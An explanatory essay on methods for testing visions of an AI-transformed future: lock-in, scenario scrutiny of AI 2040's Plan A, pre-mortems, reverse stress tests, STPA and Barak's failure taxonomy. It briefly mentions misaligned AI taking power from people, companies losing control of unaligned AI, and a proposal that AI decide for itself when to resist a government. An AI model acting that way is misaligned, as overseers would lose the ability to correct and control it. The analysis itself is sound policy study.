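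The institution also has to keep pursuing its goal. This is hard with human officials, who have their own ambitions and change from one generation to the next. AI systems could be kept to the goal by testing them in many simulated situations, having other AI systems supervise them, and regularly resetting them to an earlier state. Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this premise than of the others, because an AI has to learn about the world to be useful, and what it learns might change its values. An institution that feared this enough could prevent it by forbidding new philosophical ideas, or even new technology, but it would then be stable only because it had stopped all progress.

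Finally, the institution has to survive attacks and disasters. If most of the world's economic and military power supported it, it could run more AI systems than there are people, use them to watch for rebellion, and keep backups and energy sources that would survive an asteroid impact.

If all three premises hold, such an institution is possible, though the authors don't claim that anyone will build one. Dominance looks like the hardest condition to meet, because rival powers would have to agree or one would have to defeat the rest. Karnofsky's argument for the importance of this century relies partly on lock-in. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he named lock-in as a weak point and called his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

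Others object that societies have never stayed the same for long. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it drops into a slot. The comparison shows that past change doesn't guarantee future change, but it gives no reason to think there is a stable state that society could settle into. We need the three premises to support that claim.

A bad arrangement that lasted for one century would be harmful enough, so a tester doesn't have to believe that one could last for millions of years. Even over a century, success at alignment, the first step in Altman's plan, would supply much of what lock-in requires, because a system that faithfully serves good goals could serve bad ones just as faithfully. There may also be no single moment to watch for. Finnveden and colleagues expect that a government could start with enough stability for a few decades and add more over time.

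### Stability that people want

Some arrangements should be hard to reverse. A constitutional right protects people only if a passing majority can't abolish it, and a ban on a weapon that could destroy civilization has to hold every time. OpenAI's proposed public fund would protect people poorly if a government that no longer needed their work could cancel it. Finnveden and colleagues write that some stability may be necessary to prevent a worse lock-in later. They suggest institutions that resist every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection.

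AI could also help two countries that don't trust each other keep the peace. They could program their military AI to obey a treaty, provided each could inspect the other's systems. But unbreakable commitments are dangerous when they are threats. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a country could use AI to commit itself irrevocably to retaliating against an attack, even if retaliation would hurt the country too. The threat might deter an attack, but nobody could stop the retaliation if a false alarm triggered it.

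Keeping options open also has a drawback. If 100 schools in the earlier example all use one tutor, the next school gains 200 points from their experience. If they split evenly between two tutors, it gains only 100. In exchange for that lost benefit, the schools have a second tutor to turn to if the first proves harmful. This trade makes more sense for a tutor whose effects on children will take years to appear than for the direction in which clocks turn.

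### Who can leave, who can amend it, and what expires?

A tester can ask three questions about any vision. Who can leave, and what would they lose? Who can change the rules, and could they still do so if the most powerful participants objected? Which parts of the arrangement end unless people renew them? *Better Futures*, a Forethought essay series that includes MacAskill's, proposes "explicitly temporary commitments" as one way to keep options open.

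| Arrangement | Who can leave? | Who can amend it? | What expires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tutor for schools | A school, if it can take its records and lessons with it | The company, unless the contract gives schools a say | The contract |
| OpenAI's public fund | Residents can refuse the money, but many may need it | A legislature, perhaps under pressure from AI companies | Nothing, unless the law requires a review |
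| Amodei's coalition of democracies | Members, if they can manage without its chips; other countries cannot escape its military lead | Presumably its members | Nothing, since Amodei hopes the lead might be permanent |
| A weapons ban that AI enforces | Ideally nobody | Only those whose consent the treaty requires | The methods of enforcement could, while the ban stays |

The answers can change as an arrangement succeeds, so the tester should answer for its first day and for ten years later. A country with its own AI industry might join Amodei's coalition, then close that industry down because the coalition's chips and models were better. It would then no longer have the means to leave, even though it still had the right to. Voters within the coalition could lose their say in a similar way if their governments came to rely on AI instead of on voters' work and taxes. A tester would also ask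 what could make the coalition give up its lead if one of its leading members stopped being a democracy.

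## What comes to light when a vision is written out year by year?

Amodei's coalition might look very different in its tenth year than on its first day, but his essays don't describe the years in between. Scenario scrutiny is a way to explore what could happen in those years. It means testing a proposal by writing a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. The idea comes from *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay by the AI Futures Project. The same forecasting group produced AI 2027, a scenario in which a race to build superintelligence leads to disaster.

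The group thinks many AI policy proposals fail when written out year by year. A writer may find no believable route to the good ending, or one with side effects that the proposal's supporters never mentioned.

### How to write the story

The writer imagines the proposal taking effect and keeps asking what happens next. At each step, the writer checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others have done. If a company in the story could double its profits by moving abroad, the writer has to let it move or explain why it stays.

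Real actors sometimes fail to act in their own interests because of ignorance or a failure to coordinate. The essay allows for this as long as the story gives the reason. One reader objected that some leaders act on ego or whim, citing tariffs. A writer can include such a leader, but the leader has to be just as erratic in years when that hurts the plan.

Other people can test the finished story by asking what would happen if, for example, alignment were much harder than the writer expects, or the head of an AI company secretly wanted to be a dictator. The group's tabletop exercises, in which people play the actors in a scenario, serve a similar purpose.

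Even a one-page success story is better than none, but a plausible story doesn't show that a proposal is good. The AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint and cost estimate that a construction firm submits with a bid. A client can turn away firms that can't provide them, but doesn't have to hire every firm that can.

### Six weaknesses

The essay lists six weaknesses that a story can expose, and several of the published visions have them.

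Some proposals are "applause lights", appeals to values that nobody opposes. The essay's example is a call for democratic, multinational development of advanced AI. To turn this into a story, supporters would have to decide who votes, on what, and what happens to a country that loses. Altman's "(and good governance)" lacks the same kind of detail.

Some visions rely on bad analogies, such as the argument that governments should retrain workers because retraining helped in earlier waves of automation. In a story where AI does all office work, people move to manual jobs or to jobs where customers want a human. The writer then has to say how many such jobs exist and when robots will take the manual ones. Amodei made a similar argument, but a story adds dates. If retraining takes three years and the robots arrive in two, people will finish training for jobs that no longer exist.

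Plans to "beat China" to advanced AI often have unexamined consequences. The essay quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks, "Then what?" If the United States won by a year, it could sabotage Chinese AI projects, sell China a license, or simply enjoy its economic growth until China caught up. These choices lead to very different worlds, and a plan that ends with victory doesn't specify which to make. Amodei also doesn't say what the coalition in his "eternal 1991" would do each year to stay ahead.

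A plan can also depend on an actor passing up an advantage for no apparent reason. Someone who writes about an AI safety treaty may forget that the signatories would otherwise be racing each other and are probably looking for ways out of the treaty.

Inconsistencies are easier to see on a single timeline, such as the one between Amodei's hopes for pensions and his expectations about jobs. The writer would have to say what year most people stop working and who pays for pensions after that.

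Finally, a proposal can miss the main problem. In the essay's example, an American company is using AI to speed up its research fifty-fold without knowing whether the AI is aligned, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company may lose control of the AI if it continues, but it loses its lead if it stops. A law that makes AI companies pay for harm they cause does little about either danger, though the essay accepts that it could help against misuse or as part of a larger package. The essay suggests testing a modest policy like this by looking for a future in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is.

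Most of these weaknesses would stop a plan from working. To find the harms of a plan that works, the writer has to continue the story past the point where it succeeds. California's small tomato growers, for example, went out of business only after the mechanical harvester succeeded.

### What the method costs

The AI Futures Project admits that scenarios have drawbacks. A story follows a single path and can't easily show which steps the writer is sure of, so readers may argue about details that don't matter. It also takes longer to read than a list of principles, which is a problem for busy officials.

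Writers can also mislead themselves, because they may grow more confident while still confused about whatever they skipped. The group thinks anchoring is perhaps the biggest risk. Writers may plan for one future that is not very likely, even if it is their best guess, and vivid detail can make it seem more likely. The group recommends using outside reviewers and writing several scenarios that start from different conditions.

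### AI 2040: Plan A

The most detailed use of this method is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project released on July 9, 2026. It sets out "Plan A", which the group calls its positive vision for avoiding catastrophe and reaching a flourishing future. In the launch post, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe Plan A more modestly as "the least bad plan we currently know of".

Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains its rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). America makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when they would benefit. The group recommends the plan but doesn't expect anyone to adopt it. They do predict that, if someone did, the plan would have the effects the story describes.

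In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Neither trusts the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. They take control of the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centers that the other side can inspect. The group estimates they could find 98.5 percent of the existing chips. AI companies also have to make their research public.

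The two countries enforce the deal by keeping the ability to disable each other's AI chips, which the group calls "mutually assured compute destruction." Nearly all American data centers are in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China's are in Canada, where the United States could do the same. Each country's chips also need regular coded messages from the other to keep running.

In the early 2030s, both governments raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and use it for alignment work inside heavily guarded data centers. AI becomes able to do most white-collar jobs, and Americans receive a "citizen's dividend" that rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe an economy that roughly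 doubles every year.

Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AI is aligned, they give it the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make policy, but none of them could launch a nuclear attack during a coup.

Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. He says arms agreements tend to collapse, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. A country that hid the remaining 1.5 percent of its chips might also develop superintelligence in secret after a little over a decade. Eventually, better chips and software would let people train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts, for similar reasons, that a complete halt would collapse within years or decades.

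The group's supplements concede a great deal. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk r were constant, then

(1 − r)¹⁰ = 0.52, so r ≈ 6.3 percent.

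At that rate, the deal would have about a 49 percent chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040, and a 27 percent chance of lasting 20 years. A longer pause gives researchers more time to work on alignment but also makes the deal more likely to fail before they finish.

### What the writing changed

The clearest benefit came before publication. The AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had AI that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing, the group realized that the countries would struggle to check each other's compliance because much of the necessary technology didn't exist. It then added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification" earlier in the story, named after the American program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. The group says this also changed its current policy priorities.

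Alexander expects the technology to take one to two years to develop. For a deal in 2029, work would therefore have to start by 2027 or 2028, possibly before either government wanted one. Readers could easily miss this problem in a list of policies without dates.

The story also addresses a danger that comes from the plan's success. Suppose America's economy grows by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent. If they start at the same size, after ten years America's is larger by a factor of

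(2.5 / 2)¹⁰ ≈ 9.3.

America could then easily defeat China, so China would have reason to abandon the deal long before that. The plan confines the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties can monitor.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* reports that ideas which seemed good often conflicted with another part of the vision, forcing a choice between them. This is good evidence that scenario scrutiny can improve a plan, though it comes from the people who promote the method.

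### Forecast or wish?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo helped critique drafts of Plan A and then published his remaining objections as *Selective Optimism*. He calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and says readers can't tell which parts its authors want and which they included for realism. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses these objections in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

The handover of power in 2040 is Ngo's main example. It could be the best future the authors can imagine, or only the best one they consider achievable. The difference matters because a handover could be very hard to reverse. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, and Mowshowitz says the authors would too. In an online discussion of *AI 2040*, one author conceded that making AI philosophically competent enough for this role could be very difficult, and wished the group had thought about it more carefully.

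The group has partly accepted Ngo's criticism. It said it wished it had separated description from recommendation more clearly, and that it wrote a supplement on the plan's assumptions partly to make that distinction clearer.

Ngo also suggested removing the dates after the deal begins. Mowshowitz disagrees, arguing that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have attacked it for leaving them out. Numbering the years from the start of the deal might satisfy both. The writer could still notice that a treaty needs technology nobody has built, but readers would be less likely to take 2040 as a target.

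Ngo also worries that treating a race with China as the default could help cause one. He expects disruption at home to make both governments cautious. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, replied that people in Washington already think in terms of a race and the scenario has to reflect this. In *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work published the day after the release, Larsen (2026) invited people to write a version in which the United States first regulates AI at home. Ngo's worry is the reverse of Merton's self-defeating prediction, because the forecast could help cause the harm it describes.

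### If the deal breaks

The deal in Plan A slows progress in AI software but lets the amount of compute keep growing. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to people who stop a fire at the city gates and then fill the city with dry wood. If the deal broke down, the new compute could speed up an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly develops more capable AI.

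Davidson calculates that compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The authors estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. In general,

speed-up = f^n,

where f is the speed-up from one tenfold increase and n is the number of such increases, two by 2033 and four by 2040. Larsen gives a slightly different estimate, in which a tenfold cut in compute makes the process six times slower, with an 80 percent confidence interval of 3.5 to 8. The table assumes that adding compute has the opposite effect, and that the explosion would have taken a year without the extra compute.

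| Speed-up from each tenfold increase | Duration if the deal breaks in 2033 | Duration if the deal breaks in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (Larsen's low end) | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 (Davidson's figure) | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (Larsen's best guess) | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 (Larsen's high end) | 6 days | 2 hours |

These durations are probably too short. A reader of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research takes time regardless of compute. If an experiment needs a week to give results, more chips won't make the week pass faster. Suppose one-tenth of the original year consists of such waiting. Even with a 625-fold speed-up of everything else, the explosion would take

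365 × (0.1 + 0.9 / 625) ≈ 37 days.

That is still about ten times as fast as before, so the objection weakens Davidson's numbers more than the argument.

The threat to destroy a cheater's data centers is supposed to prevent all this. Davidson doubts that a country could detect cheating and respond within days, and doubts even more that it would choose to. Under nuclear deterrence, a country holds back from attacking because it fears retaliation. Under Plan A, the same fear would protect a cheater, because a country that attacked the cheater's data centers would expect to lose its own in return.

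China would have a further reason to hold back, because destroying the data centers would leave it much further behind the United States. In the scenario, China has 20 percent of the world's compute in 2040 and the United States has 35 percent. Each country also keeps some chips in storage that would survive, and the United States has ten times as many of these as China. To stop a cheater from rebuilding, the countries would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which Davidson thinks would amount to most of the physical economy.

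One possible solution Davidson considers is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers automatically. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would be as dangerous as under an irrevocable promise to retaliate. Davidson leans toward limiting compute first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add compute later if this proved unsafe, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy data centers they had already built.

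How serious the problem is depends on what would happen without Plan A. Davidson argues that speeding up an uncontrolled intelligence explosion adds little risk if it is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, but that the plan could make matters much worse if the danger is only 10 percent. Davidson is still sympathetic to the plan overall. Larsen accepts that a version based on limiting compute might address the concern and be easier to enforce, and would like someone to write it as a scenario.

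### Who settles a dispute?

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, whom the group considers a constructive critic, asks what would happen if the two governments disagreed about which AI research was safe. Plan A describes how they would detect a forbidden practice and how they could destroy each other's data centers, but it barely describes how they would decide what to forbid. In one episode, a practice becomes unacceptable because most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

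Governments would probably want to know the procedure before making their economies so vulnerable. But a procedure that suited Washington might be unacceptable to Beijing, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. 1a3orn also notes that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but experts might disagree about whether an AI project had broken the rules. Either government might then use the threat of destruction to win an unrelated argument.

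One author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author thought the plan would still improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. That may be true, but the story relies on governments reaching sensible decisions together, and without a procedure there is no way to check whether real ones would.

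1a3orn's other main objection concerns privacy. Inspectors need physical access to the computers that run AI, and in this future people use AI for almost everything. 1a3orn reads the scenario as limiting consumers' fully private use to about one-millionth of the computing power it allows for use that isn't fully private. The author replied that surveillance could be worse under every alternative except a complete halt, and that the plan could still work with more privacy.

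### Krier's objections

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to the scenario format. He says critics have to argue within the writers' assumptions, and it isn't hard to design a story that favors a particular outcome. The amount of detail can also make a scenario seem more coherent than it is.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues from the group's experience that writing a coherent scenario is very difficult. But a coherent scenario can still rest on a false assumption. Writers who all believe that AI will soon transform the economy can check their scenario for contradictions without finding out whether that belief is true. The group's more persuasive reply is that a scenario at least forces its writers to make claims about the future that others can criticize, which most policy papers avoid. Larsen says nobody has publicly worked out proposals such as OpenAI's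 industrial policy paper and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* in comparable depth.

Krier argues that the inspections would catch countries that broke the deal but wouldn't stop governments from abusing their new powers. The group replies that the American government can already look inside data centers and take control of companies, and that publishing AI research would let outsiders see what officials see. In the discussion below the response, an author conceded that Plan A involves governments more than the present system does, which is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects governments to handle it badly.

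Krier also doubts that the American economy will grow by 50 percent in 2032, and thinks the group moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that can legally and reliably replace nearly all workers. The group says it has given detailed arguments that Krier ignores, and accuses him of misrepresenting several of its views, for example by saying that Plan A would nationalize AI companies. Some readers found the accusation unfair because several of the supposed misrepresentations looked to them like ordinary disagreements.

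The consequences of the dividend depend most on how fast growth is. If AI took people's jobs while growth stayed modest, governments might be unable to afford the dividend. If growth were as fast as the authors expect, people would be rich but have little leverage, like the residents of the imaginary country whose wages had collapsed. The authors treat this as a danger and say the pause gives people more time to notice it.

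Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks such disputes come mainly from differing expectations about AI progress. He would like both sides to agree in advance on signposts, such as unemployment above 25 percent, that would make them more open to a slowdown. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, because people have passed many earlier red lines in AI almost without noticing.

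### Who found which problem?

The authors found several problems that stood between their plan and its success, while outsiders concentrated on how the people in charge might behave.

| Problem | Who raised it | The authors' response |
|---|---|---|
| Countries lack the technology to check compliance | The authors, while writing | Added a program to develop it |
| Unequal growth leads to a new arms race | The authors | Confined the fastest growth to monitored zones |
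| The deal falls apart over time | The authors | Estimated the risk and set a faster pace |
| Extra compute makes a collapse more dangerous | Davidson, who also commented on a draft | Rely on the threat of destruction, but welcome a version that limits compute |
| Governments have no agreed way to settle disputes | 1a3orn, though the authors had debated it | Left it open and invited proposals |
| Governments abuse their control over AI | The authors, then Krier and 1a3orn more forcefully | Rely on public research and on spreading AI among more countries |
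| The US government takes over AI companies | Csaba Tóth, a reader | Krier's critics among the authors say the president already has much of this power |

Tóth, commenting on Kokotajlo and colleagues' launch post, applied their method better than they did. In their scenario, the 2028 presidential candidates compete to offer ever more dramatic AI policies. Tóth asks why none of them promises to take over the AI companies, which would be easy to explain and probably popular. A government that believed superintelligence was that dangerous would have little reason to leave it in private hands.

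The rule that America makes only good choices helps to explain this gap. It makes it possible to show what a good policy could achieve, but it also exempts the American government from the test applied to everyone else, which is whether they are following their incentives. Friedman objects that a stress test can't simply assume the political change on which the policy depends. One possible reply is that the scenario was never meant to predict this change. But the rule also hides harms that would follow if the change did happen, because a government wise enough to sign the deal in 2029 could have a very different president by 2033.

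The people of Canada and Mongolia are easy to overlook for a similar reason. Kyle Corbitt, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centers, especially ones placed there so that the United States could easily destroy them. Mowshowitz thinks they might if they were paid enough. Even if the plan succeeded, they would live next to military targets, and a writer telling the story from Washington and Beijing has little reason to ask what that would be like. A tester could write a second version set in a Canadian town, and a third in which the next American president inherits the inspectors, the shutdown messages and control over the dividend, and uses them to stay in office.

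## What is gained by assuming the vision failed and asking why?

A tester can assume that a plan has already gone wrong and look for the cause, instead of following the plan forward until something goes wrong. Project teams do this with the pre-mortem, bank supervisors with reverse stress tests, and safety engineers with STPA (system-theoretic process analysis).

### The pre-mortem

A pre-mortem is an exercise that assumes a plan has failed and asks what caused the failure. *The Pre‐Mortem*, a training handout from the US National Weather Service, gives the steps from a book by the psychologist Gary Klein, who developed the exercise. Once everyone knows the plan, the leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and sees a disaster so complete that the team members are no longer speaking to each other, but the ball doesn't show what caused it. Everyone spends three minutes writing down possible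 causes, then they take turns reading out one item at a time until someone has recorded them all on a whiteboard. The team deals with the two or three worst problems first, meets again about the rest, and rereads the list every three or four months.

Klein thinks that people who merely ask what could go wrong still assume that the plan will work, which limits the problems they think of. They may also keep quiet to avoid seeming disloyal. In *The premortem*, Collins retells one of Klein's examples, from a military project to write software for planning air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a previously silent team member pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it.

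The exercise worked because one of the participants knew about the laptops. If the engineers and plant breeders who developed the tomato harvester had run a pre-mortem on it, they would probably have come up with a good list of mechanical problems but not mentioned small farms.

The leader also has to describe the failure carefully. If the failure is that AI never cured cancer, the team will discuss feasibility. To find harms that success could cause, the leader could say that it is 2045, the cures have arrived, incomes have tripled, and most people wish their country had chosen differently.

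### The 30 percent claim

Advocates often say that pre-mortems improve foresight by 30 percent. The number comes from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, the only research that Klein cited in a 2007 article on the method. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

According to Collins, people in the study who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, and the extra ones may all have been bad, so the study does not support the word "correctly".

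A pre-mortem treats the failure as certain and places it in the past. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington varied these two features separately. In their first experiment, certainty strongly affected how people explained an event, but whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference. The leader of a pre-mortem therefore needs to tell people that the plan failed, rather than ask what might go wrong, but doesn't need to help them picture 2045 vividly.

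### Does a pre-mortem improve a plan?

Klein tested the method with Elizabeth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins in 2010. Their abstract, in the *Book of Abstracts* of ISCRAM, a crisis management conference, describes 178 people who evaluated a university's plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic. Some did a pre-mortem, while others critiqued the plan, listed its pros and cons, listed only its cons, or served as a control group. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan more than any other method. Collins puts the effect at about twice that of either kind of list.

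Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before, and nobody carried out the flu plan to see whether it would work. After participants proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. The solutions may have improved the plan, or participants may have felt reassured because they had an answer to every objection. An AI company that held a pre-mortem and wrote a reply to each item could end up more confident than it should be.

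Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, asked 53 students about a university's plan to make everyone change their passwords after a security breach. Students who imagined the plan failing lost confidence compared with a control group, while those who imagined it succeeding did not differ from the control group. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference between doing a pre-mortem alone and doing one in a group. With so few students, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate difference.

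Better evidence comes from a study by Gallop and colleagues, which examined the risks people found. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reports that 51 experienced project professionals used a pre-mortem and 50 used brainstorming. According to Collins, teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to replace a torpedo's fuse, which needed a direct hit, with one that would set it off near its target. A panel of experts rated the results without knowing which method each team had used.

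The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and suggested better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the severe surprises that had hit the real project the task was based on. This is encouraging, but the 101 participants formed only 17 to 25 teams. Dickinson also cites an experiment with 111 auditors in which pre-mortems beat brainstorming on both the number and quality of possible frauds identified. But the auditors knew their subject well, and nobody has comparable experience of transformative AI.

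A pre-mortem can also lead people to blame the wrong causes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports on three studies and a pilot in which a total of 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident but tended to blame luck, the weather and other things outside their control. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals thinking about their own performance, so teams may behave differently. Still, staff at an AI company could easily spend a pre-mortem blaming China, regulators and a public backlash but none of the company's own decisions. A leader could reduce this risk by asking everyone to name at least one cause that the people in the room control.

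Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used pre-mortems in government, warn that news of one could leak and undermine support for a strategy. Opponents could also use the exercise to water the strategy down. Miller and Rosenblum therefore held theirs quietly, with a trusted group and no written record. Secrecy may make officials more candid, but it excludes most of the people a vision would affect. An organizer could hold separate sessions for officials and for those people, then publish one list of the causes of failure, without participants' names.

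### Starting from a bank's collapse

An ordinary bank stress test starts with an event, such as a severe recession, and calculates the bank's losses. A bank can pass because nobody thought of the event that would ruin it. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators began requiring reverse stress tests, which start from the collapse of the business and look for events that would cause it.

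The British bank Northern Rock shows why it helps to start by assuming failure. In 2007 it met its capital requirements, but it depended on borrowing from financial markets. When those markets stopped lending, it needed emergency support from the Bank of England, and worried customers lined up to withdraw their savings. A test that began with a recession could have missed this danger, whereas assuming that the bank would be unable to pay its debts next week would have led testers quickly to ask who lent it money.

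In a reverse stress test, a bank first defines the point at which its business can't continue. It may reach that point before it runs out of money, for example if other banks refuse to deal with it. The bank then looks for events or combinations of events that would bring it there, and judges how plausible each is. If one is too plausible, the bank changes its business or builds up reserves.

The imaginary country whose government came to live on company taxes can go through the same test. Suppose its leaders promised that AI would leave people better off on average. The promise fails if average income drops below its old level of $12,000, so with 10 million residents the margin is

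($13,000 − $12,000) × 10 million = $10 billion a year.

If wages and spending on public services stay the same, the promise fails once the government loses more than $10 billion of its $200 billion in revenue. That would happen if company taxes fell by about 6 percent, or if any one of the five big companies left, since each pays $36 billion. To keep the promise for a year after one of them left, the government would need $26 billion in savings.

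Defining the failure point is harder when the harm has no natural unit, as with the loss of political influence. The tester can then choose an event, such as a government still being in office a year after losing an election. The tester works backwards from that event, asking whose obedience the government needed to stay in office and why they obeyed. If the answer is an AI system that takes orders from one office, the tester has found something to fix.

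### Looking for missing control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STPA from the observation that accidents can happen even if no part breaks. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software registered the jolt of its legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, but the engineers had not allowed for how the two would interact.

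The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them, then draws the control structure, which shows who directs whom and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks whether harm would follow if it were missing, wrong or badly timed, or if it stopped too soon or went on too long. Finally, the analyst asks why the instruction might go wrong in that way. Often the reason is that the person or machine in control has an outdated picture of the situation.

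An agency might use AI to decide who keeps disability benefits. Citizens elect a legislature, the legislature passes laws for the agency, the agency gives rules to the AI, and the AI decides on citizens' payments. Information returns through appeals, reports and the news. The loss to prevent is people going without benefits they are entitled to. The dangerous condition is that the AI applies a rule the legislature would reject and nobody corrects it.

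| Control | Missing | Wrong | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens over the legislature | Few complain, because the letters give no reason they could dispute | They blame slow officials and demand more automation | The next election is two years away |
| Legislature over the agency | No law makes the agency explain its decisions | The budget rewards the agency for cutting payments | Lawmakers act after a year of hearings |
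| Agency over the AI | Nobody checks a sample of decisions | Officials write a rule that excludes people whose illness comes and goes | Officials change the rule only after many appeals succeed |
| AI over payments | It doesn't reopen old cases after the rule changes | It stops payments exactly as the bad rule requires | It restores payments after people have lost their homes |

The AI in this example could make no mistakes at all and still do more harm than the officials it replaced, because it works faster. Suppose a million people receive benefits and the rule wrongly excludes 2 percent of them. If nobody reopens their cases before the rule changes,

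people wrongly cut off = cases reviewed per week × share wrongly excluded × weeks until correction.

If officials review 2,000 cases a week and correcting the rule takes eight weeks, 320 people lose their benefits. If AI reviews 100,000 cases a week, 16,000 people lose them. To keep the number at 320, the agency would have to correct the rule in about a day. It could instead try each new rule on a small number of cases first, or program the AI to stop cutting payments when appeals rise sharply.

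STPA is good at finding such delays, but it doesn't measure how likely they are. Its diagrams can also hide that a recipient has no motive to act. If lawmakers no longer depend on citizens, complaints could arrive on time and change nothing. For each line of control, the tester should therefore ask why the recipient would obey.

### Barak's five kinds of failure

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) applies the pre-mortem to AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, begins with Amodei's promises of cured diseases and longer lives, then asks readers to imagine that the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity. This premise allows for both failures of the technology and harms that follow from its success, and Barak sorts them into five overlapping kinds.

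The first is catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to build biological weapons or launch cyberattacks. Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because it makes bugs cheap to fix and could give even a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. He is less sure about biology. AI models that refuse to help with weapons can delay misuse, but he wants people to use that time to develop vaccines faster, detect viruses better and check orders for synthetic DNA.

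Misalignment could lead AI systems to harm people or take power from them. Power could also become concentrated in a few people, through extreme inequality or because a government turns authoritarian. Barak fears AI tax officials who would never leak, expose wrongdoing or resign when told to pursue a leader's opponents. He notes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive branch, the kind of delay STPA is designed to find. A geopolitical shift could give authoritarian countries power over democracies.

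Barak thinks the most likely kind of disaster is a "hot mess", a combination of lesser problems with no single cause. This resembles Bales's account of interacting harms, but Barak tells it as a story. People blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of datacenters. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest clients. After terrorists use AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack, the US government restricts new models to national security and to research inside AI companies. Rumors spread about what the secret models can do, and China starts its own secret program. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

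Two of the steps toward war are attempts to prevent harm. Slower construction responds to fears about jobs, and the restrictions respond to terrorism.

### Remedies that make other failures worse

The essay's most useful point for someone testing a vision is that a remedy for one failure can worsen another. Barak's main example is the choice between restricting the best AI and distributing it widely. Restricting it to trusted users makes it harder for terrorists to get, but gives those users an advantage over everyone else. Wide access lets journalists, courts and citizens check a government that uses AI, but may also help terrorists. The table applies this reasoning to several remedies Barak discusses.

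| Remedy | Failure it could prevent | Failure it could worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Only trusted users get the best models | Misuse | Concentrated power |
| Everyone gets the best models | Concentrated power | Misuse |
| AI systems decide for themselves when to resist a government | Concentrated power | Loss of human control |
| Companies keep no records of private AI use | Surveillance | Undetected misuse |
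| Companies stop training new models for a time | Misalignment | Concentrated power, if the leading companies keep their lead |

A team can look for such conflicts by running the pre-mortem twice. The second time, it assumes that its remedies worked as intended and the country still ended up in serious trouble.

Barak accepts some restrictions but wants them narrow and aimed at measurable risks. He would keep the best AI widely available, use AI to monitor for misuse, and give the bodies that oversee government their own powerful AI. He argues that a North Korean intelligence officer might try an American model if the worst outcome were a refusal, but would hesitate if the attempt could expose the whole operation. The threat of exposure may deter a spy who has an operation to protect, but it would do less to stop someone who plans to die in an attack.

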